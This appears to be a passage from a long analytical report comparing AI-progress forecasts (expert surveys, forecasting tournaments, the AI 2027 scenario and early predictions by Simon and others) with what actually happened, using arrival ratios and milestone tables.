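The two graders agree on 31 of the 32 milestones. They differ on the high-school history essay, which Levermore marked in February 2023 as unreached and Alexander marked that June as reached in 2023. Alexander's introduction puts it in 2022, which would make it a year early instead of exactly on time. The verdicts remain uncertain despite the close agreement, because both men had to interpret the same vague wording and may have made the same choices.

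His count of late milestones is hard to reproduce. In his table, five were overdue and two more arrived a year after the forecast date, which makes seven, even leaving out one that was half a year late. He presumably didn't count one of the small misses.

The even split is also less impressive than it looks, because no milestone forecast for 2026 could be late yet. All six early milestones had a median of 2026, and all seven late ones had a median of 2022 or before. Alexander left out nine other milestones with a 2026 median because they were still pending, so the balance between early and late was bound to change as they were resolved.

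Alexander also notes that AI missed only one of the dates by which the researchers were 90% sure it would reach a milestone, the one for Angry Birds. But only three of those dates had passed when he wrote, so the researchers were wrong about one in three. Three cases are too few to say whether they were overconfident.

### The 2022 rerun

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, keeping almost all the questions identical. The respondents had again published at the same two conferences, but only 45 of about 740 had taken part in 2016 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

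Alexander also graded these forecasts in June 2023 and found nine milestones early and none late. Eight of the nine fell outside what he calls the 90% range, because they happened before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening.

The absence of late milestones tells us nothing, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The nine early ones were also not nine separate surprises:

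- AI had already reached the poker milestone and two more before the survey began. The respondents put grouping new objects into classes and writing simple Python in 2025, four years after Alexander says AI could do both.
- ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.
- The ninth was the history essay.

AI had already reached three of the 32 milestones at the time of the survey, and six of the other 29 arrived within a year. The researchers had given at least five of those six less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon. If they gave each of the 29 less than a 10% chance, they expected fewer than three to arrive within the year. That is a clear underestimate, but most of it comes from failing to foresee one product.

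Some of the gradings for ChatGPT are also generous. The factoid milestone requires a program to find answers on the internet and beat an expert who also has internet access, but ChatGPT could not search the web at launch. The sorting milestone requires a program to learn to sort without being given the form of the solution, but ChatGPT had trained on a lot of text about programming. Another milestone requires a program to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, and ChatGPT's ability to discuss some games is weak evidence that it could do this.

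These doubts matter more for the 2022 forecasts than for the 2016 ones. The sorting and factoid milestones were already late by the 2016 forecasts when ChatGPT appeared. The explanation milestone was forecast for 2026, so it would have been early even if it had arrived three years after ChatGPT.

The 2022 respondents' errors about the order of the milestones are harder to excuse. Alexander puts the correlation between their expected order and the actual one at only 0.1 to 0.2. They again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still hadn't done so a year later. Todd's finding that AI experts forecast too little progress over the 18 months to October 2026 resembles the 2022 result more than the balanced one from 2016.

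### Platt's law

One explanation for the difference between the two surveys is that respondents give a habitual number of years rather than forecast a date. Under Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, people seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away, whatever year it is. That is soon enough to be interesting but too distant for anyone to ask which line of research leads there.

Alexander suggests that something similar happens with smaller milestones. Respondents may say that an easy-sounding task is about three years away, a medium one five to ten and a hard one about fifty, because those numbers sound sensible. They would give much the same answers in 2016 and 2022. If AI reached a milestone in 2023, a forecast of "seven years" would look prescient if made in 2016 but much too slow if made in 2022.

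Between the two surveys, the forecast dates for the 32 milestones slipped by a median of three years. They would have slipped by six years if researchers had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, and by zero if they had kept to their original dates. The mean slip was only about one year, because three dates moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and a bestselling novel by 14.

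A slip of three years does not by itself show bad forecasting, though. The lognormal forecast used earlier had a median of 10 years and a spread of 1. If the milestone is still pending after six years, the forecaster can rule out all the earlier dates. The original forecast gave a 70% chance of waiting longer than six years, so the new median is the time by which that chance falls to 35%, which is 14.8 years after the first forecast. A calibrated forecaster would therefore make the date almost five years later, without considering which dates sound sensible.

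Calibration can't explain which dates slipped most. Alexander's figures give a median slip of three years for the 21 milestones still pending in mid-2023, and four and a half years for the 11 that AI had reached by then. The researchers had pushed back their dates further for milestones that were imminent or already past than for the rest.

Forecast dates have sometimes moved earlier. A 2019 survey went back to some of the original respondents, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers now expected many milestones sooner than in 2016, including assembling Lego and composing a Top 40 song. AI Impacts warns that this survey reworded many of the questions, so the change may not be real. In the 2023 survey, which used the original wording, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had later dates and three had earlier ones. These answers do show the tendency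 that Platt's law describes, but it is weak and news can override it.

### The list in December 2026

The median date in the 2016 forecasts has now passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, counting only respondents who named years. It has passed for 21 in the combined forecasts, which also include respondents who named probabilities.

Both gradings stop in the first half of 2023, so the table separates final verdicts from those that later events could change. A milestone that was overdue in mid-2023 is late even if AI has reached it since. "Open" marks a milestone that was pending in mid-2023 and has since fallen due, so it may have arrived early, late or not at all. A question mark means the grading is doubtful. Dates from the 2016 survey are medians from respondents who named years, and those from the 2022 survey are Alexander's figures.

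| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | On time (2019) | Both graders |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Late | Both graders |
| Group new objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | On time (2021) | Both graders |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II | 2021 | 2025 | Late? | Both graders |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | Late | Both graders |
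| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | Late (2022?) | Both graders |
| Answer factoid questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | Late (2022?) | Both graders |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Late | Both graders |
| Provide phone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Late | Both graders |
| Write a history essay | 2023 | 2025 | On time (2023?) | Alexander only |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Late? | Both graders |
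| Recognise an object seen once | 2024 | 2027 | Open | Both graders |
| Beat the best at Go from few games | 2024–25 | 2032 | Open | Both graders |
| Write simple Python | 2026 | 2025 | Early (2021) | Both graders |
| Rebuild a scene from video | 2026 | 2027 | Early (2021?) | Both graders |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2027 | Early (2022?) | Both graders |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | Early (2022?) | Both graders |
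| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Early (2022) | Both graders |
| Explain its moves in games | 2026 | 2031 | Early (2022?) | Both graders |
| Learn to translate from subtitles | 2026 | 2028 | Open | Both graders |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Open | Both graders |
| Play a random new game after ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Open | Both graders |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Open | Both graders |
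| Win a 5K race on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Open | Both graders |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Open | Both graders |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Open | Both graders |
| Imitate a Taylor Swift song | 2026 | 2027 | Open | Both graders |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | Open | Both graders |
| Decode a newly found language | 2036 | 2032 | Not due | Both graders |
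| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not due | Both graders |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Not due | Both graders |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Not due (see the mathematics results) | Both graders |

That makes six milestones early, three on time, eight late, 11 open and four not due. If AI reached all 11 open milestones before their median dates, 17 would be early and eight late, but if it reached none of them, six would be early and 19 late.

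Some of the 11 are easy to guess. Current systems can very probably recognise an object from one picture and read a passage aloud about as well as a voice actor, though dating either milestone would require proper grading. The total seems likely to match what the researchers expected. Their answers implied that about 13 or 18 milestones would arrive by mid-2026, depending on the wording of the question. By Alexander's count, AI had reached 11 three years earlier, so it needed two more to match the lower figure and seven to match the higher one.

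The robot milestones are stricter than their short labels suggest. For laundry, a robot has to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee. Alexander's table gives the standard as "the best humans", which is harder, but Levermore used the survey's wording and also found the milestone unreached. It was still pending after seven years, which is at least 1.3 times as long as forecast. For Lego, a robot must build any set from the pieces and the instructions, using hardware not designed for the job. For the race, a two-legged robot has to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. The verdicts on Lego and the race depend on what robots have done since 2023.

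The game results are harder to interpret because the survey asked what a top laboratory could do, not what it would choose to do. Angry Birds had an arrival ratio of at least 1.75 by mid-2023, and StarCraft II at least 1.4. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional StarCraft players by 2019, though not the very best, so a little more work might have been enough to beat them too. A company that could be building chatbots has even less reason to work on Angry Birds. Lack of interest may therefore explain part of the apparent slowness in games.

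The same problem affects Go, since a laboratory that can easily generate millions of games has little reason to stay within the milestone's limit on training games. The due date is also uncertain. Respondents who named years put it around the end of 2024, but the combined forecast was 17.6 years, or about the beginning of 2034.

### How the HLMI date moved

Researchers who misjudge individual tasks might still have a reasonable view of the overall pace. The combined forecasts for HLMI and FAOL give some idea of how stable that view is.

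| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Years until 50% | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

Platt's law, which predicts a constant wait, fails badly here. Grace (2022) pointed out at the time, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, that the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by eight years since 2016. The forecast date had hardly moved. The wait then fell by another 13 years in little more than a year. The forecast date for FAOL instead moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then moved 48 years earlier.

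The 2023 survey's expansion from two publication venues to six probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. The more obvious cause is ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the 2024 answers in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests a further move towards earlier dates, although the forecast for solving a famous mathematics problem did not come any closer that year.

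Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a third estimate, a median of 19 years from 2023, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. This method assumes that the remaining progress will be as easy as the progress so far, and that human-level performance in each area would add up to HLMI.

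The forecast date for HLMI has moved largely independently of the milestone dates. Between 2016 and 2022, most milestone dates moved later, while the HLMI date moved a year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the 32 milestone dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. In 2023, researchers also expected truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants to be automated later than they had expected in 2016, but AI researchers to be automated sooner.

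If respondents had worked out their HLMI date from the tasks that machines still had to master, these forecasts would have moved together. Instead, respondents seem to have answered each question separately, and ChatGPT seems to have changed their answers to the broadest question most. An error in the milestone dates is therefore weak evidence of an equal error in the HLMI date. Multiplying 24 years by the arrival ratio of the early milestones assumes a link that the researchers' answers don't show.

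## Forecasting tournaments and panels since 2021

Participants in forecasting tournaments assign probabilities to the possible answers to precisely worded questions, and they usually earn money for accuracy. Respondents to the ESPAI, by contrast, answered in round numbers of years and lost nothing if they were wrong. Most tournament questions about AI since 2021 have concerned benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare models, with deadlines between a few months and a few years away. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they did not make the same mistake on all other questions.

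### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MMLU, on which the best model then scored 44%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 90% for experts in each subject. Another was MATH, a set of contest problems for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. According to Planned Obsolescence, computer-science undergraduates solved 40% to 90% of these problems, and the best model solved about 7%.

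| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. They forecast scores of 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so they expected AI to reach 50.3% in about May 2025, 3.8 years after the contest began. AI reached that score in ten and a half months, an arrival ratio of 0.23.

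The size of the first-year miss was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters would then have badly underestimated the June 2023 score, because they expected only 21%.

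The contest also had design faults. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, and the prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark. But these faults can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH from a group with a good record, which used software without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% in 2026, although AI reached that level in 2022. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he thinks most of his colleagues expected even slower progress.

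Extending the trend would not have helped much. MATH's designers had found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva's developers trained a language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Hardly anyone had tried these techniques on MATH before. A low score on a new benchmark may mean only that few people have worked on it, so a forecast should allow for a large jump.

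Some forecasters learned from the surprise. For the 2023 deadline, Steinhardt listed the improvements he could foresee and estimated how much each would raise scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to his median. Metaculus users did about equally well, but Hypermind's forecasts of the MMLU score were again far too low.

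The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus and examined the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Open Philanthropy found no bias in either direction.

This is weak evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI. Some of the computing questions, for example, were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also poor, only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over all the permitted answers.

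### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions in the XPT in 2022, so their accuracy can be compared directly. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results of four AI tests, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

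| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', probably by a factor much closer to 3 than to 65. Multiplying the probabilities in each column and comparing the products gives about 65, but this treats the four outcomes as independent, and all four came from better language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is only about 3, the typical ratio between the two columns.

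The superforecasters were partly wrong about what AI could already do. In the first round, at about the time Minerva scored 50% on MATH, they gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They raised their forecasts considerably in later rounds, when at least one participant cited the Minerva result as a warning.

Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. When participants forecast the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030, the experts and superforecasters both ended up between $100 million and $180 million. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence described this as far too low and predicted a run of more than $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on the post pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures, then lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

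Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule can do well on such questions and still miss a jump like Minerva's.

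Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The climate results show that superforecasters don't underestimate progress in every technology.

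### LEAP forecasts and their outcomes

LEAP began in 2025 and surveys superforecasters, members of the public and a panel of 339 experts on new questions every month, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd compares several of the panel's forecasts with later results.

Two of the measures are benchmarks. FrontierMath has several hundred problems, about a quarter of them at research level, with answers such as numbers or matrices that a program can check. LiveCodeBench Pro has programming contest problems.

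A third measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate falls below a given level. LEAP sets that level at 80%, so a time horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, however long the model itself takes.

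The last measure is annualised revenue, a company's current rate of sales expressed as a yearly amount.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | Todd | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours | Median expert | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
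| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI passed Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks about a year early. Counting from August 2025, when he joined LEAP, the arrival ratio is at most 0.3 for each. Most of the panel forecast lower figures than he did, so the typical panellist underestimated progress by more.

One reason he gives is that he underestimated small gains in low scores. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because steady progress multiplies low scores rather than adding to them. The Hypermind forecasters may have made the same mistake. They expected the MATH score to less than double in the first year, but it doubled nearly three times. Counting doublings works only while scores are low, since scores can't exceed 100%.

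Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected time-horizon forecasts for the end of the year, in a survey that gave 1.5 hours as the best figure so far. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result close to both medians, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

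Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so the published figure of 1.5 hours was out of date when the survey opened or soon afterwards. AI had therefore not made most of a year's expected progress in under three weeks. Much of the error came from the starting point, as with Minerva and the XPT.

The panel also forecast when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Todd forecasts six hours by the end of 2026, which he says is on track. If that is right, and growth continues at the same rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in about April 2027.

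People who study AI forecasting for a living have had similar trouble. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, using METR's easier standard of 50% success. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March this seemed clearly too conservative. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She thought for a while that it had, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous.

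AI revenue also grew faster than forecast. Revenue is a useful check on the benchmarks because it depends on what customers buy, and a developer can't raise it just by training on similar problems. Use of AI at work was slightly higher than forecast too. Most of the forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. These results don't contradict the panel's view that GDP and employment would change little at first, because a company can sell a great deal of AI before it noticeably affects total output.

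### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

One of the largest misses was in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that are going wrong. Most expected it after 2030. According to the study, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the wait was six months or less, the arrival ratio (the actual wait divided by the forecast wait) is about 0.1 or lower.

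The experts had treated this capability as a distant possibility when it was about to arrive. The error mattered because they also linked the capability to danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test.

A trial later in 2025 suggests the opposite. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading language models of that summer. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 77 people.

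| Group of novices | Superforecasters | Virologists | All forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 16% | 40% | 27% | 5.2% |

Of about 76 people in each group, five succeeded without AI and four with it. The overall median forecast implied about 20 successes with AI. Forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices without AI. This was especially true of the virologists, who may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But most forecasters also expected AI to make a large difference, and the study detected none.

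The virology test measured knowledge, which AI acquired years ahead of the forecasts. The trial tested whether that knowledge would get a beginner through weeks of practical work, and by mid-2025 it had not. AI would therefore look far ahead of the forecasts in biology on a list of milestones that included only the test, and behind them on one that included only the trial.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

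The best record on benchmarks comes from a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Of the 421 participants, 73% had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less, and few were senior researchers. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, on which human experts score 1. Cybench uses tasks from security competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks. Epoch AI gives the following medians and results.

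| Measure | Known at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. According to Epoch AI's original figures, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, so the people who gave them judged their own uncertainty well. However, only about a third of participants gave usable ranges, and they were probably the more careful ones.

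The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made after it were about 10 points too high.

Some forecasts were much higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer thought 75% on FrontierMath by the end of the year was a reasonable forecast. Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as "No". Yet a forecaster who had confidently expected 85% by then would have been only about nine months too early, because the score was 94% by September 2026. LEAP's panellists erred much more in the other direction. Most predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026, although they had at least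 six more months of evidence than AI Digest's participants.

The most likely explanation is that AI Digest's readers followed benchmarks closely, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who have less reason to. If so, a good part of the tendency to forecast milestones too late comes from how little attention many forecasters pay to AI. That would be easier to correct than a deeper misunderstanding of how AI develops.

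Attention helped less on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, and only 58% of participants gave an 80% confidence range that included it. Participants had been given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with the correct one, even those who expected revenue to triple in a year would have forecast only about $19 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risks from its models from "medium" to "high", which participants had given only a 30% chance. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

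### *AI 2027*

AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* described. Lifland and Kokotajlo first put its overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%. Both figures are averages of very different results. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

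Other parts of the score depend on judgement. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that Lifland and Kokotajlo published with the scenario. That graph contained an error. AI's speed-up of AI research looks well behind schedule, mainly because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their original estimate was another mistake about the starting point, this time in the optimistic direction.

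*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress is running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, which had been one of the slowest items. The largest miss was public concern about AI, which barely moved in the survey used to measure it. There is also no sign of China merging its leading AI projects, which the scenario predicted by mid-2026. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

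A pace of 75% corresponds to an arrival ratio of 1.33, so AI has progressed more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. That doesn't mean it has progressed more slowly than the scenario's authors expected, since their medians were later. Lifland, one of those authors, had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder". At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach a slightly easier milestone in mid-2027, when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI could therefore progress more slowly than in the scenario and still produce a superhuman coder before Lifland's median.

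### Comparing the groups of forecasters

In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders did not underestimate it at all. But the review covers only the 18 months to October 2026, when AI was improving unusually fast, so anyone who expected rapid progress was bound to look accurate. Todd also wrote it before some of the deadlines had passed, which biases the count towards underestimates, as it does in any list of recent forecasts. This hardly matters for FrontierMath, because 94% is so far above 32%. It matters more for Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he admits may be too high.

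Todd also sat on the panel he was scoring. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had some interest in finding that progress was fast, though he is open about his own errors.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is rather kind. By his own rule of thumb, their arrival ratios were as high as 3, nearly as large an error as his own on FrontierMath. Their error looks smaller partly because their promises were for the near future. Company leaders also know about models that the public hasn't seen, and they benefit when people expect a lot from AI. Nobody seems to have scored a full list of their predictions, so this part of the ranking is based on Todd's general impression.

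How the other groups compare depends on the subject and the year. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions in 2022, but superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology and the laboratory trial. LEAP's superforecasters had been more conservative than its experts, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

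Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts or the public. LEAP asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Discounting superforecasters' current forecasts because of their XPT results may mean correcting for an error they have largely corrected themselves.

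Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores is also weak evidence of accuracy about HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what HLMI would require.

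## Predictions that AI has met late or not at all

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but many older predictions, and many recent ones by companies, were far too optimistic. These failed predictions should be scored the same way as the milestones that arrived early.

### Herbert Simon's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made perhaps the best-known failed forecast in the field with his colleague Allen Newell. In an email, Simon (1998) explained that they made four predictions at a conference in 1957 and published them the next year. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

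Simon was extrapolating from what computers had just begun to do. In the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he mentions a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played checkers fairly well and a third that composed music. He expected later steps to come as quickly as the first.

The chess prediction took 40 years to come true, an arrival ratio of 4. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that counts, the ratio is 3.9. But if "discover" means that the computer must also think of the theorem, the prediction may still be unmet after 69 years. The predictions about music and psychology have no clear test.

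Even for chess, whether AI was late depends on whose forecast one uses. Deep Blue's win in 1997 came 30 years late by Simon's forecast, exactly on time by David Levy's and 14 years early by Ken Thompson's.

### How common early optimism was

Others shared Simon's optimism, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that people often exaggerate how optimistic the field was. After reading several histories of AI and looking up many of the original predictions, he concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that.

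The table lists the main early forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI that Muehlhauser collected. All are counted as pending, so each ratio is a minimum.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Arrival ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, mathematician | 1959 | About 1979 | 3.4 |
| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | 3.3 |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | 4.0 |
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | 1.7 |
| Good | 1970 | About 1994 | 2.3 |
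| Survey of 67 computer scientists (median) | 1972 | 2022 | 1.1 |

Good's first forecast was more careful than most. He guessed that if it happened within a century at all, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The wait so far is 67 years, about 20 multiplied by 1.5 three times, so he was too early and far too confident.

Simon's 1960 forecast, which the XPT's superforecasters dated to 1965, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. This defence is not very convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is greater in other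 jobs. Simon predicted that people would still have work, but his claim about what machines could do was wrong.

Another famous quotation probably doesn't belong on the list. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

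The 1972 survey is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. About 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the median answer was 50 years, longer than in most later surveys, although the questionnaire seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50. If today's models already have "intelligence at adult human level", as the survey put it, the median respondent was about right. If AI reaches that level only in 2047, it will have taken 75 years, 1.5 times as long as the median forecast.

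The most optimistic people were also the most likely to publish. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the data that AI Impacts used gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The effect seems smaller for predictions in general. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases move the median by less than a decade.

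The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task. Some worked well, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI that individuals had published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that expectations had risen too high. The superforecasters' view that AI had attracted over-optimistic predictions throughout its history is therefore too strong, at least for those two decades.

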